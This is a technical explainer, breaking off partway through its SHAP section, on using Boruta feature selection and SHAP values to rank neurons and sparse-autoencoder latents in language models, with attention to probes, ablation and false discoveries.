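# Ranking neurons and features inside neural networks with Boruta and SHAP

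## Units, probes and three meanings of importance

Feature selection is the statistical task of finding which of many measured variables help to predict an outcome. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, now apply feature selection to the networks themselves. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, before it predicts the next word. Some of those numbers track recognisable properties, such as whether a review is favourable or a noun is plural. One layer can hold thousands of numbers, and ranking them narrows the search to a few dozen that a person can study. Two common ranking tools are Boruta, which tests each variable against shuffled copies, and SHAP, which assigns each variable a share of the prediction.

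Researchers rarely stop at the ranking. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which researchers pick internal quantities by how they vary with a behaviour across ordinary prompts, then switch them off or turn them up to change the behaviour. Whether this intervention is sound depends on what "important" meant in the ranking.

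### The units inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. In LLaMA2-7B, a mid-sized model, this list has 4,096 numbers, or dimensions.

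Neurons sit in the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. That part multiplies the residual stream by a weight matrix, then applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately. Each output of that function is a neuron's activation. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, point out that this separate treatment makes a single neuron more likely to be meaningful by itself. Residual dimensions lack this advantage because nothing in the architecture ties a concept to one axis of the stream. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use the term more loosely and call any single output dimension a neuron. By that definition, BERT base has 768 neurons per layer and 64 per attention head.

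An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over other tokens and brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. Its output is a vector, so ranking heads requires reducing each head to a single number, such as the share of its attention that falls on a given part of the text.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of a finished model. Its encoder converts the activation vector into a much longer list of latents, most of which are zero on any given token. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. The rebuilt vector doesn't exactly match the original. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites a test in which inserting an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 worsened its predictions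 to the level of a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

SAEs exist because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. One explanation is superposition, in which a network that needs more concepts than it has dimensions stores them along overlapping directions. Suppose concept k is present with strength s_k and adds d_kj · s_k to neuron j. The neuron's activation is then the sum of d_kj · s_k over all concepts, and it responds to every concept whose d_kj is not zero. If the concepts vary independently, the covariance of neurons i and j is the sum of d_ki · d_kj · Var(s_k) over all concepts, so neurons that share concepts will generally be correlated. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that polysemantic neurons also arise without superposition, when concepts have orthogonal directions that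 do not line up with the neurons. Units are also correlated because concepts occur together in text. For example, a latent for praise will often be active near text that activates a latent for films.

### The activation table and the probe

To rank units, a researcher runs n labelled texts through the model, records the values of p units for each, and puts them in a table with n rows and p columns. Each unit has a value at every token, but the table holds only one per text, so the researcher must also choose a token (often the last) or take the average or maximum over the text. Gurnee and colleagues warn that after averaging over a passage, researchers can no longer tell a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs.

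The running example is sentiment. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older type than the transformer, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. Its internal state had 4,096 units. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences marked positive or negative, has 6,920 labeled training sentences, so recording every unit for each sentence gives a table of 6,920 rows by 4,096 columns. Tables built on SAEs are wider. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used sentences from the same source, recorded 32,768 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small at the last token, and scored their rankings on 2,000 sentences.

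A probe is a separate classifier that learns to predict the label from such a table. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a trained, frozen model f that turns a text x into activations f_l(x) at layer l, and a probe g that maps those activations to a property z. The probe is usually linear. It computes a score b + w_1·x_1 + … + w_p·x_p and predicts "positive" when the score exceeds zero.

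When the data has more columns than rows, a linear probe can often fit any labels, even random ones, so researchers test it on texts held out from training and penalise large weights. The choice of penalty affects the ranking. An L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, drives most weights to exactly zero; in Xie and Al-Moubayed's probe, about 1,400 of 32,768 weights stayed nonzero. An L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, tends to spread weight across groups of correlated units.

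### Association, reliance and dependence

Take one neuron and the label "positive review". Three separate facts could earn the neuron the word "important".

- **Association:** the neuron's values differ between positive and negative reviews. The table alone settles this, through a correlation or a difference in averages.
- **Probe reliance:** the probe's predictions change when the neuron's column changes. This is a fact about the probe, and another probe trained on the same table may differ.
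- **Model dependence:** the model's own output changes when someone changes the neuron inside the running model.

Testing model dependence requires an intervention. Ablation replaces the unit's value, often with zero or with its average over many texts, while steering adds a chosen amount to it. The model then finishes its computation from the altered state, and the researcher compares its output with the original. For sentiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the difference between the scores that GPT-2 gives to "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. Their units were SAE latents, so they edited the latent and decoded the result back into the model. They compared this with a run that was encoded and decoded without any edit, so that the SAE's own error would not count as an effect.

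The three facts come apart in both directions.

| The neuron | Associated with the label? | Does the probe rely on it? | Does the model's output depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duplicate that the probe passes over | Yes | No | Possibly |
| A noise reader | No | Yes | Possibly |
| A dead end | Yes | Yes | No |
| A constant | No | No | Yes |

Radford and colleagues' sentiment neuron is similar to the duplicate. It is very strongly associated with sentiment, since a threshold on that one unit classified 92.30% of IMDb film reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier on all 4,096 units. The model's output also depends on it. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews that mostly matched that sentiment. Yet when Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the neuron from a sentiment classifier's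 inputs, accuracy barely changed and in some cases may have improved. A hundred randomly chosen neurons did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The other neurons held enough information about sentiment that a probe could do without this one.

Statisticians call the noise reader a suppressor variable. Let neuron A equal sentiment plus text length, and let neuron B equal text length, which in this example carries no information about the label, sentiment. A probe with weights 1 and −1 computes A − B and recovers sentiment exactly, so it relies on B as heavily as on A. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, work out a noisier version in which A carries the label plus noise of standard deviation s_1, B carries only noise of standard deviation s_2, and the two noises have correlation c. The best linear classifier then weights B by −c·s_1/s_2 for each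 unit of weight on A. This ratio can be arbitrarily large if B's noise is small enough relative to A's. A large probe weight is therefore not evidence that a neuron is associated with the label, and Haufe and colleagues show that many popular importance scores have the same problem.

A neuron is a dead end if it tracks sentiment but no later layer uses it. A probe can still read sentiment from it, because probe training doesn't involve the model's output. Belinkov reports an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. There is little direct evidence about dead ends among SAE latents. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compared latents in GPT-2 Small with 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven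 matches met its criteria, too few to estimate how common dead ends are, and one of the seven was causally inert.

Real models also contain constant units. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a handful of activations thousands of times larger than the rest that hardly change from one text to another. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token, which the model processes without seeing anything after it, so they cannot hold the sentiment of the review that follows. Setting them to zero raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly it predicts) from 4.88 to 5,729 and cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 71.94% to 37.50%. Setting them to their average left perplexity at 4.88 and accuracy at 71.92%. The model needs these activations even though they carry no information about the input. The result of an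 ablation can therefore depend heavily on the replacement value, since zero tests whether the unit's presence matters and the mean tests whether its variation does.

Ablating a single unit can also fail to reveal its causal role. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal case in which two nodes, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output, because B suffices, but forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1. Such misses will not be rare in a network with as much redundancy as the sentiment example suggests.

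### Marginal and conditional relevance

The duplicate and the noise reader also show that a unit can be associated with the label in two ways. A unit is marginally relevant if its values, taken alone, carry information about the label. It is conditionally relevant if it adds information once the values of the other units are known. Neuron B above is marginally irrelevant but conditionally relevant given A. An exact duplicate of an informative neuron is marginally relevant but conditionally irrelevant, because it adds nothing once the other copy is known. A "null unit" under a marginal test can therefore be relevant under a conditional test, and vice versa. In a layer with many correlated units, the two tests may select very different sets of units.

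Whether to keep duplicate units depends on the purpose of the selection. Minimal selection looks for the smallest set of units that predicts the label well, so it keeps only one of two duplicates, while all-relevant selection keeps both because it looks for every unit that carries information about the label. For Radford and colleagues' network, a minimal set for film reviews comes close to a single neuron. The all-relevant set must be far larger, because a hundred random neurons also did well.

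The minimal set is enough for someone building a lightweight sentiment detector, but someone who wants to find where the model represents sentiment, or to remove it, needs the all-relevant set, since an overlooked duplicate can still carry the same information. An L1 probe tends towards minimal selection, and which of two duplicates it keeps can depend on chance variation in the data, so a zero weight does not mean that a unit is uninformative. Exact minimal selection also takes a lot of computation, because 4,096 neurons form about 8.4 million pairs, and Gurnee and colleagues note that finding the best subset of a given size is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. They first filtered neurons by the difference in average activation between classes.

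### Chance findings among thousands of units

Suppose a researcher tests every column of the table for association at the conventional 5% level. If all 4,096 units are null, the expected number of false positives is 4,096 × 0.05, or about 205. For 32,768 latents it is about 1,638. Even if 50 of the 4,096 units were informative and the test detected all of them, it would also flag about 202 null units, so about 80% of the "discoveries" would be false.

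Correlation between units leaves the expected count at 205 but makes the actual count vary more, because correlated null units pass or fail together. A block of similar units that all pass can therefore look like replication when it is a single chance result.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers it to about 0.000012 here, so the test misses weak effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of null units among those selected. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the tolerated rate by each rank divided by 4,096 to get a cutoff for each p-value. It then finds the largest p-value at or below its cutoff and selects all units with p-values up to that value. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

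*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "active" regions because they had deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons. The language-model counterpart is a BERT network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Across 300 film-review sentences, a number of its internal components correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. Correction should remove these false positives.

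Correction was not enough to resolve another experiment in the same work. Linear probes on 1,000 reviews predicted sentiment well above chance from every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 copies of the network with random weights. This is probably because words such as "awful" have a detectable effect on the activations even when the layers above them are random. Units in a random network can therefore be truly associated with the label, and pass any test against shuffled labels, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

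## Boruta: testing each feature against shuffled copies

Boruta is a feature-selection method that uses the data table to estimate how high a useless variable can score by chance. Kursa and Rudnicki (2010) presented it in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package* with gene-expression studies of cancer in mind. Such studies measure thousands of genes, often in fewer than a hundred patients. A biologist who wants to understand the disease needs to find every gene connected with it, a task called all-relevant selection. A researcher who wants to find every unit that carries sentiment has the same task.

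Simpler methods can overlook redundant variables, whose removal barely changes a classifier's accuracy, and variables that matter only in combination, which may show no correlation with the label. *Wrapper Algorithm for All Relevant Feature Selection* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2026), the manual of the current R package, illustrates both problems with a small table. The label is 1 when exactly one of two binary columns, A and B, is 1. Neither column alone predicts the label better than a coin flip, but together they determine it. Three more columns ("A or B", "A and B", "not A") are redundant because they are computed from A and B, and the last three are noise. An all-relevant method should return every column except the noise.

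*The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2011) defines the two kinds of relevance that all-relevant selection looks for. A variable is strongly relevant if removing it alone always makes an ideal classifier worse. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adds information to some set of other variables. An exact duplicate of a sentiment neuron is weakly relevant. The noise reader from the previous section is strongly relevant, even though it carries no information about sentiment by itself. A unit is null in this sense if it adds no information to any set of other units.

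### Random forests and permutation importance

Boruta normally gets its scores from a random forest, a classifier made of hundreds of decision trees. A decision tree sorts examples by a series of threshold questions, such as whether neuron 812 exceeds 0.3. The training algorithm starts with all the examples in one group, finds the question that best separates positive from negative reviews, splits the group and repeats the search in each part. The usual measure of separation is Gini impurity, which for two classes is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of positive examples in a group. It is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 for a group with only one class.

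Two kinds of randomness make the trees differ. Each tree trains on n rows drawn with replacement from the n available, which leaves out about 37% of the rows. Each split is also chosen from a random subset of the columns, typically as many as the square root of the total. The strongest columns are often missing from this subset, so some trees split on weaker and redundant units. The forest predicts by majority vote of the trees.

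To compute permutation importance, the algorithm measures the accuracy of tree t on the rows that tree did not train on, shuffles unit j's values among those rows, and measures the accuracy again. The drop in accuracy is d_tj. The unit's raw importance is the average of d_tj over the trees that use the unit. By default, Boruta divides this average by the standard deviation of d_tj across trees. Kursa and Rudnicki call the result a Z score, but it does not follow the standard normal distribution. A value of 3 therefore has no fixed p-value, and Boruta needs another way to decide which scores are high.

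Impurity importance, an alternative that takes less compute, adds up the reductions in impurity at all the splits that use a unit. *Tree Depth and Sample-Quality-Associated Features* (Chowdhury and Kamal, 2026) notes that it can favour variables with many possible thresholds. In a table that mixes neurons and SAE latents, it can therefore favour neurons, which take a different value on almost every text, over latents, which are usually zero. Both measures describe the forest, which is a probe, and neither involves the language model's output.

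### The algorithm

One run of Boruta has five steps.

1. Copy the column of every remaining unit and shuffle each copy's values across the examples. These copies are the shadow features.
2. Train a random forest on the units and shadows together, and compute the importance of every column.
3. Find the highest importance among the shadows. Every unit that scores above it gets a hit.
4. For each undecided unit, compare the number of hits so far with a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. Confirm the unit if it has significantly more hits than expected, and reject it if it has significantly fewer.
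5. Remove the rejected units, discard all shadows, and start the next run with new shuffles.

The procedure stops when every unit has a decision or the number of runs reaches a limit. The 2010 paper describes step 4 only as a two-sided test against the best shadow. *Effect of hyperparameters on variable selection in random forests* (2023) specifies the binomial test on the hit counts and the Bonferroni correction for the number of variables. The defaults in the 2026 manual are a significance level of 0.01, 500 trees per forest and at most 100 runs. Units still undecided at the end remain "tentative". The package offers a weaker rule for these, which confirms a unit if its median importance is above that of the best shadow.

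*Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) stresses that Boruta is a procedure built around an existing importance measure, rather than a measure itself. Any classifier that scores its inputs can replace the random forest, and the BorutaShap package uses SHAP values as the scores.

Kursa and Rudnicki demonstrated the method on Madelon, an artificial table of 2,000 examples and 500 variables. Five variables are noisy coordinates of points that determine the label, 15 are linear combinations of those five, and 480 are noise. Boruta confirmed 20 variables and rejected 480 after training 51 forests in 1.86 hours. In ten further splits of the data, a forest trained only on the confirmed variables had a test error about 18 percentage points lower than one trained on all 500. A forest trained on the same number of top-scoring variables from a single ordinary forest did about equally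 well. On this table, Boruta helped by determining how many variables to keep, since one forest already ranked them well.

### A layer of 4,096 units

Suppose a researcher applies Boruta to the sentiment table of 6,920 sentences and 4,096 units. The first forest trains on 8,192 columns, half of them shuffled copies. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.01 by 4,096, which gives a significance threshold of about 2.4 in a million for each unit.

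A unit that gets a hit in each of the first n runs has a binomial probability of 1/2^n. This is 3.8 in a million after 18 runs, which is too high for Boruta to confirm the unit, and 1.9 in a million after 19 runs, which is low enough. Run 19 is therefore the earliest at which Boruta can confirm a unit or, by symmetry, reject one. After 20 runs, a unit with 20 hits has a probability of about 1 in a million and is confirmed. A unit with 19 hits is not confirmed, because the probability of at least 19 hits in 20 runs is 21/2^20, or about 20 in a million.

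As runs accumulate, the test can confirm a unit with a smaller share of hits and reject one with a larger share. At run 100, it confirms units with at least 73 hits, rejects those with 27 or fewer, and leaves the rest tentative. The number of units has little effect on how many runs the first decisions take. With 32,768 SAE latents, they come at run 22. These figures apply the full corrected significance level to confirmation and rejection separately. If the test split the level between the two, the first decisions for 4,096 units would come at run 20.

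### Why the significance level is not an error rate

The binomial test assumes that a unit has a 1/2 chance of a hit, but a null unit's chance is far lower. A null unit's score comes from the same distribution as the scores of the 4,096 shadows, so each of the 4,097 scores is equally likely to be the highest, and the unit's chance of a hit in the first run is 1 in 4,097. A unit with a 1/2 chance of a hit typically scores as high as the best of the 4,096 shadows, which is already an extreme score. The test decides whether a unit is clearly above or below that threshold, and its significance level of 0.01 is not the probability of confirming a null unit.

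Boruta is less cautious than this suggests, because its runs are not independent. If they were, a null unit would have practically no chance of 19 hits in a row. But although each run reshuffles the shadows and grows a new forest, the units' values and the labels stay the same. A null unit that happens to be higher in this sample's positive sentences will be higher in every run. More runs can show more precisely whether the unit scores above the best shadow in these 6,920 sentences, but not whether it would in 6,920 new ones.

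To estimate the size of the problem with a simplified model, suppose that all 4,096 units are null, that each unit's score depends only on its chance alignment with the labels, and that the shadows' scores are fresh draws from the same distribution in each run. The expected number of units with a hit is then about 1 in the first run, and the expected number with at least one hit in k runs is about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, which is 3.5 for k = 19. At run 19, Boruta rejects every unit without a hit and stops making shadows of them. The three or four remaining units had some of the highest scores out of 4,096, and Boruta now compares them with the best of only about five shadows. They will get a hit in almost every later run, and Boruta will eventually confirm them.

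Under the same model, the best null unit and the best shadow from each of the 19 runs are 20 draws from one distribution. All the units go without a hit only if the best one scores lowest of the 20, which happens one time in 20. Boruta would therefore confirm at least one unit about 95% of the time in a layer that contains no information about the label.

The measured rate is similar. Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak (2017), in *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets*, simulated 5,000 variables for 100 individuals with an outcome that depended on none of them. Boruta selected four to five variables on average, or about 0.1%. That many errors hardly matter in a list of 500 confirmed units, but they matter a great deal if Boruta confirms only five and a researcher takes this as evidence that the layer represents the property.

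The remedy is to test the confirmed units on texts that were not used to select them. Chowdhury and Kamal designed their study this way. They restricted every step that used the labels to the training data and kept a separate test set that they used only once.

### Several tokens from one text

Shuffling a column gives a fair comparison only if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis any reordering of the unit's values is equally likely. Reviews by different people roughly meet this condition, but tokens from the same review do not, because they share a topic, an author and a label.

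Suppose a table has 200 reviews with 100 tokens each, and every token has the label of its review. A null unit that tracks the topic barely changes within a review, so its chance correlation with the label depends on 200 independent reviews and is typically about 1/√200, or 0.07. Shuffling its values across all 20,000 rows breaks up the reviews, so its shadow's correlation is typically only about 1/√20,000, or 0.007. The best of 4,096 such shadows reaches about 0.027. If importance followed correlation, about 70% of such null units would score above the best shadow in most runs.

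A real forest may do even worse, because the rows a tree leaves out are tokens whose neighbours from the same review are usually in its training set. The tree can therefore fit the values typical of one review and apply that review's label to the left-out tokens. The unit then improves accuracy on the left-out rows without carrying any general information about sentiment.

Using one row per text avoids the problem. A researcher who needs token-level rows can shuffle values between whole texts and leave out whole texts when growing each tree. Prompts written from a common template need the same precautions, because a thousand sentences from ten templates may behave more like ten examples than a thousand.

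### Correlated units and weak effects

Correlation between columns causes a different problem, because it divides importance among them. If 50 neurons carry the same signal, a tree that has already split on one of them gains little from splitting on another. Each neuron then appears in few trees, and shuffling it has little effect in a tree that also uses one of the others. Having many columns makes this worse. With 8,192 columns, each split considers about 90, so only five or six trees in a forest of 500 would consider a given column for the first split.

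In 2011, Kursa and Rudnicki measured how the number of trees affects Boruta's results on a table of 3,051 genes from 38 leukaemia patients. With 500 trees per forest, Boruta confirmed 82 genes. Each doubling of the number of trees added about 25 more, up to 50,000 trees, and with 100,000 trees the total was 261. The added genes are more likely to be relevant than to have been selected by chance, because when 1,000 shuffled columns were added to the table as a control, Boruta confirmed none of them in 15 repetitions. Sentiment in a language model is probably also spread over many units, since a hundred random neurons predicted it well in Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment. The default of 500 trees may miss many of these units, so it is worth increasing the number until the list stops growing.

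Another option is to test features in groups. *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) modifies Boruta to shuffle whole blocks of columns together, which keeps the correlations inside each block, and gives one result per block. For a layer, the blocks could be clusters of correlated neurons. The result would then apply to the whole cluster and would not show which of its neurons carry the information.

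Comparing every unit with the single best shadow also reduces statistical power, and the loss grows with the number of units. If the shadows' scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of 100 would typically lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 4,096 about 3.6, and the highest of 32,768 about 4.1. A unit of the same strength could therefore pass in a small table but fail in a large one. The documentation of BorutaPy, the main Python version (*Python Implementation of Boruta Feature Selection*), describes the maximum as "too stringent" and lets the user replace it with a lower percentile of the shadow scores. However, a lower percentile lets more null units through. At the 99th percentile, about 41 of 4,096 null units would exceed that threshold in a given run.

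A much lower threshold makes the selection almost meaningless. Kursa (2013), in *Robustness of Random Forest-based gene selection methods*, compared Boruta with RF-ACE, which tests each variable against the average shadow. RF-ACE selected between 62% and 99% of all genes in four gene-expression datasets.

Rarely active units are hard to detect under any version of the rule. Li, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Novel GPU Boruta algorithms for feature selection from high-dimensional data*, built an outcome from ten of 50 variables, then replaced 99% of the values of one of those ten with a constant. The original Boruta and both of their versions failed to detect that variable. Most SAE latents are likewise zero on most tokens, so a failure to confirm a latent is weak evidence that it is uninformative.

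### Relevance that comes from other variables

Shuffling a column breaks its link to the other units as well as to the label. A unit can therefore differ from its shadow because it is correlated with informative units, even if it has no separate connection to the label.

Li and colleagues tested this by replacing five of the variables in their table with blends of relevant and irrelevant ones plus a little noise. Boruta confirmed all ten true inputs and four of the five blends. It also confirmed variable 47, which had no effect on the outcome but was an ingredient of one blend. Li and colleagues count this as an error, but it is correct under the definition of weak relevance. Subtracting variable 47 from the blend gives a cleaner reading of the blend's relevant ingredients, which is also how a noise reader helps a probe.

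Confirmed variables can also reflect a flaw in the data. Chowdhury and Kamal classified 10,469 tumours into 33 cancer types and looked for genes that tracked the number of genes detected in a sample, a sign of sample quality. About a third of the 3,000 candidate genes tracked this number within cancer types. These genes made up 5% of Boruta's top 500 with unrestricted trees and 15% with trees limited to five levels. Text length could cause the same problem in a table of activations. Kursa and Rudnicki warn in the 2010 paper that confirmation does not imply causation, because a confirmed variable and the label may both depend on a third variable.

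### False positives, power and stability in published tests

Boruta's main strength in comparisons is power. Degenhardt and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on three underlying variables. Their dataset had 5,000 columns, including 50 noisy versions of each variable. Boruta found 79% of these 150 columns. Vita, a faster method that estimates the null distribution from variables with zero or negative importance, found 62%. Recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly drops the least important variables to reach a small predictive set, found 7%. The forests had 10,000 trees, so this result does not show how well Boruta handles groups of 50 correlated columns with its default of 500 trees. In a second simulation, with 12,592 variables and 200 individuals, every method except recursive feature elimination always found the strongest effects, but no method ever found the weakest.

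The number of false positives Boruta produces varies with the data. When Kursa and Rudnicki added uniform random noise columns to four real datasets, Boruta confirmed about two of these columns in tables of 125 variables and about six in tables of 2,000 for three of the datasets. The number stayed roughly constant for the fourth. Boruta produced no false positives in the leukaemia control, and Kursa and Rudnicki suggest that this is because the irrelevant variables were distributed differently. *A random forest based biomarker discovery and power analysis framework for diagnostics* compared four forest-based methods and found one regression setting in which only Boruta kept near-perfect specificity, rejecting almost all irrelevant variables. Vita did better than Boruta in Degenhardt and colleagues' null simulation, with a median of zero false selections. But Vita needs many irrelevant variables,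 and a layer may not have enough of them if a large share of its units carries some sentiment.

Boruta's selections are moderately stable when samples are small. Kursa drew 30 bootstrap samples from each of four gene-expression tables with 38 to 102 patients and ran Boruta on each sample. In a typical run, about 55% of the selected genes were ones that Boruta selected across runs more often than chance would explain. Bootstrap samples share many patients, so agreement between them overstates agreement with new data. Degenhardt and colleagues ran a harder test by comparing selections from separate groups of people. When the outcome was sex and the variables were chemical marks on DNA, many of which differ strongly between the sexes, the two selections overlapped by about 85%. For a type of breast cancer, with gene activity measured by a different technology in each group, the overlap was below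 20%.

In Kursa's experiment, the methods selected very different genes, but classifiers trained on those genes had nearly the same error for all but one of the methods. A probe's good performance on the confirmed units is therefore poor evidence that the list of units is right.

The forest's settings can change Boruta's results more than the random seed does. BorutaPy recommends trees with a depth of 3 to 7. In Chowdhury and Kamal's 33-class task, Boruta confirmed 472 genes with trees of depth 5 and 1,659 with unlimited depth. The top 500 genes from the two settings overlapped by only 0.37 (shared genes divided by all genes in either list). Two runs that differed only in the random seed overlapped by 0.84 at depth 5 and 0.93 at unlimited depth. A tree of depth 5 has at most 31 splits, which isn't enough to separate 33 similar classes.

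In a task with five breast-cancer subtypes, the effect had disappeared by depth 8, and in subsampling tests the number of classes mattered much more than the number of examples. A two-class label such as sentiment should therefore be less sensitive to depth than a label with dozens of values, such as the language of a text. Unlimited depth is the safer setting because it did not reduce accuracy in either task.

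### Variants and running times

*Noise-Augmented Boruta* (Gharoun, Yazdanjoe and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise with the same standard deviation as the original column to each shadow column before shuffling it. It also replaces the forest with a small neural network and measures a column's importance by how much disturbing it lowers the network's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall). A single hit in 100 runs is enough to select a variable.

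On four datasets this version selected fewer variables than standard Boruta and led to slightly better predictions. With smartphone movement data it kept 104 variables to Boruta's 479, and its F1 score on held-out data was 94.3%, compared with 92.4% for Boruta. With voice recordings for diagnosing Parkinson's disease it kept 29 to Boruta's 78 and scored 81.9%, compared with 77.8%. Since the method changes the shadows, the classifier and the decision rule at once, the results do not show which change helped. The added noise doubles the variance of each shadow, so a shadow no longer has the same distribution as its unit, and the single-hit rule removes the statistical test. Gharoun and colleagues aim for the smallest set that predicts well, so their method is a poor choice for finding every unit that carries a property.

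Other variants are meant to run faster. Kursa and Rudnicki estimated in 2010 that one processor core needs about an hour per million table cells. At that rate, the sentiment table, with 28 million cells, would have taken more than a day. Kursa later replaced the forest with random ferns, a simpler kind of classifier. On data for 12,533 genes and 102 patients, this cut the running time from 31–40 hours to less than ten minutes, with similar stability.

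Li and colleagues ran Boruta's forest on a graphics processor (GPU) in two versions, Boruta-TreeImp and Boruta-Permut. Boruta-TreeImp uses impurity importance. Boruta-Permut shuffles each column and measures how much the forest's predictions change, rather than how much its accuracy falls. They compared both versions, running on one consumer GPU, with standard Boruta running on 128 CPU cores.

| Dataset | Variables | Standard Boruta, 128 cores | Boruta-Permut, one GPU | Boruta-TreeImp, one GPU |
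|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial formula | 50 | 19 min 33 s | 3 min 28 s | 4 min 41 s |
| Household energy use | 27 | 7 min 19 s | 15 min 54 s | 4 min 7 s |
| News popularity | 58 | 21 min 44 s | 13 min 59 s | 7 min 30 s |
| CT scan position | 385 | 26 min 0 s | 1 h 37 min 58 s | 55 min 2 s |
| Madelon | 500 | 9 min 47 s | 27 min 42 s | 4 min 42 s |

Boruta-Permut was slower than the standard version on three of the five datasets, and Boruta-TreeImp was slower on one. Both were at least 11 times cheaper to run on all five, largely because renting the 128-core server cost about 41 times as much per hour as renting the GPU. Boruta-TreeImp, the impurity version, was also less sensitive. It missed one of the ten relevant variables in the artificial formula and selected 16 variables on Madelon, where the standard version selected 20.

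None of these tables is as wide as a layer of a language model. Boruta-Permut makes a new set of predictions for every column, and Li and colleagues estimate that the work in this step grows with the square of the number of variables. Going from 385 variables to 4,096 would multiply it by about 113 for the same number of examples. Ordinary processors may work better for a table that wide. In Chowdhury and Kamal's cross-validation, Boruta took about 84 minutes per training table on three processor threads, with unlimited tree depth, 300 trees per forest and a limit of 50 forests. Each table had 3,000 genes and about 6,700 tumours, roughly 70% of the size of the sentiment table.

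## SHAP and BorutaShap: ranking units by shares of a prediction

Permutation importance gives each unit one score for a whole dataset, whereas SHAP gives each unit a score for each text. If a probe's score for one review is well above the probe's average, SHAP divides the difference among the units, so one neuron might account for +0.4 of it and another for −0.1. Researchers average the absolute values of each unit's shares over many texts, then rank the units by these averages or use the averages in Boruta's shadow test in place of permutation importance.

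### The Shapley formula

The rule for dividing the prediction comes from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to split a payoff among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the payoff that a group S of players can earn without the others. Player i's marginal contribution to that group is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). If the players join one at a time in random order, player i's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders. With p players, this is

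φ_i = Σ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

For a probe, the players are the units, and v(S) is the probe's expected output when only the values of the units in S are known. Suppose units A and B are independent, each is active on half of all texts, and the probe outputs 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise. On a text where both are active, the expected output is 0.25 with neither unit known, 0.5 with one known and 1 with both known. Revealing A's value adds 0.25 if A is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, so A's share is the average, 0.375, and B's is the same. The two shares sum to 0.75, the difference between the output on this text and the average output.

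Shapley justified the formula by showing that it is the only one that satisfies four axioms. The shares must add up to the total (efficiency). Two players who contribute equally to every group must get equal shares (symmetry), and a player who adds nothing to any group must get zero (dummy). A player's share in the sum of two games must be the sum of its shares in each game (additivity). Additivity is convenient for random forests because it makes a unit's share in the forest's prediction the average of its shares in the trees' predictions.

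*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods all describe a prediction as a base value plus a share for each input. Shapley values are the only such shares that add up with the base value to the exact prediction, are zero for missing inputs and satisfy a condition called consistency. Consistency means that an input's share cannot fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

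Exact computation is infeasible for most probes, because 4,096 units form about 10^1233 groups. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose approximation, Kernel SHAP, runs the probe on a sample of groups and fits a weighted linear regression with one coefficient per unit. This is still slow, because it has to estimate 4,096 coefficients for every text. Much faster methods exist for linear probes and decision trees.

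### Leaving a unit out

A trained probe needs a value for every unit, so SHAP has to replace the values of the units outside S. There are two common ways to do this.

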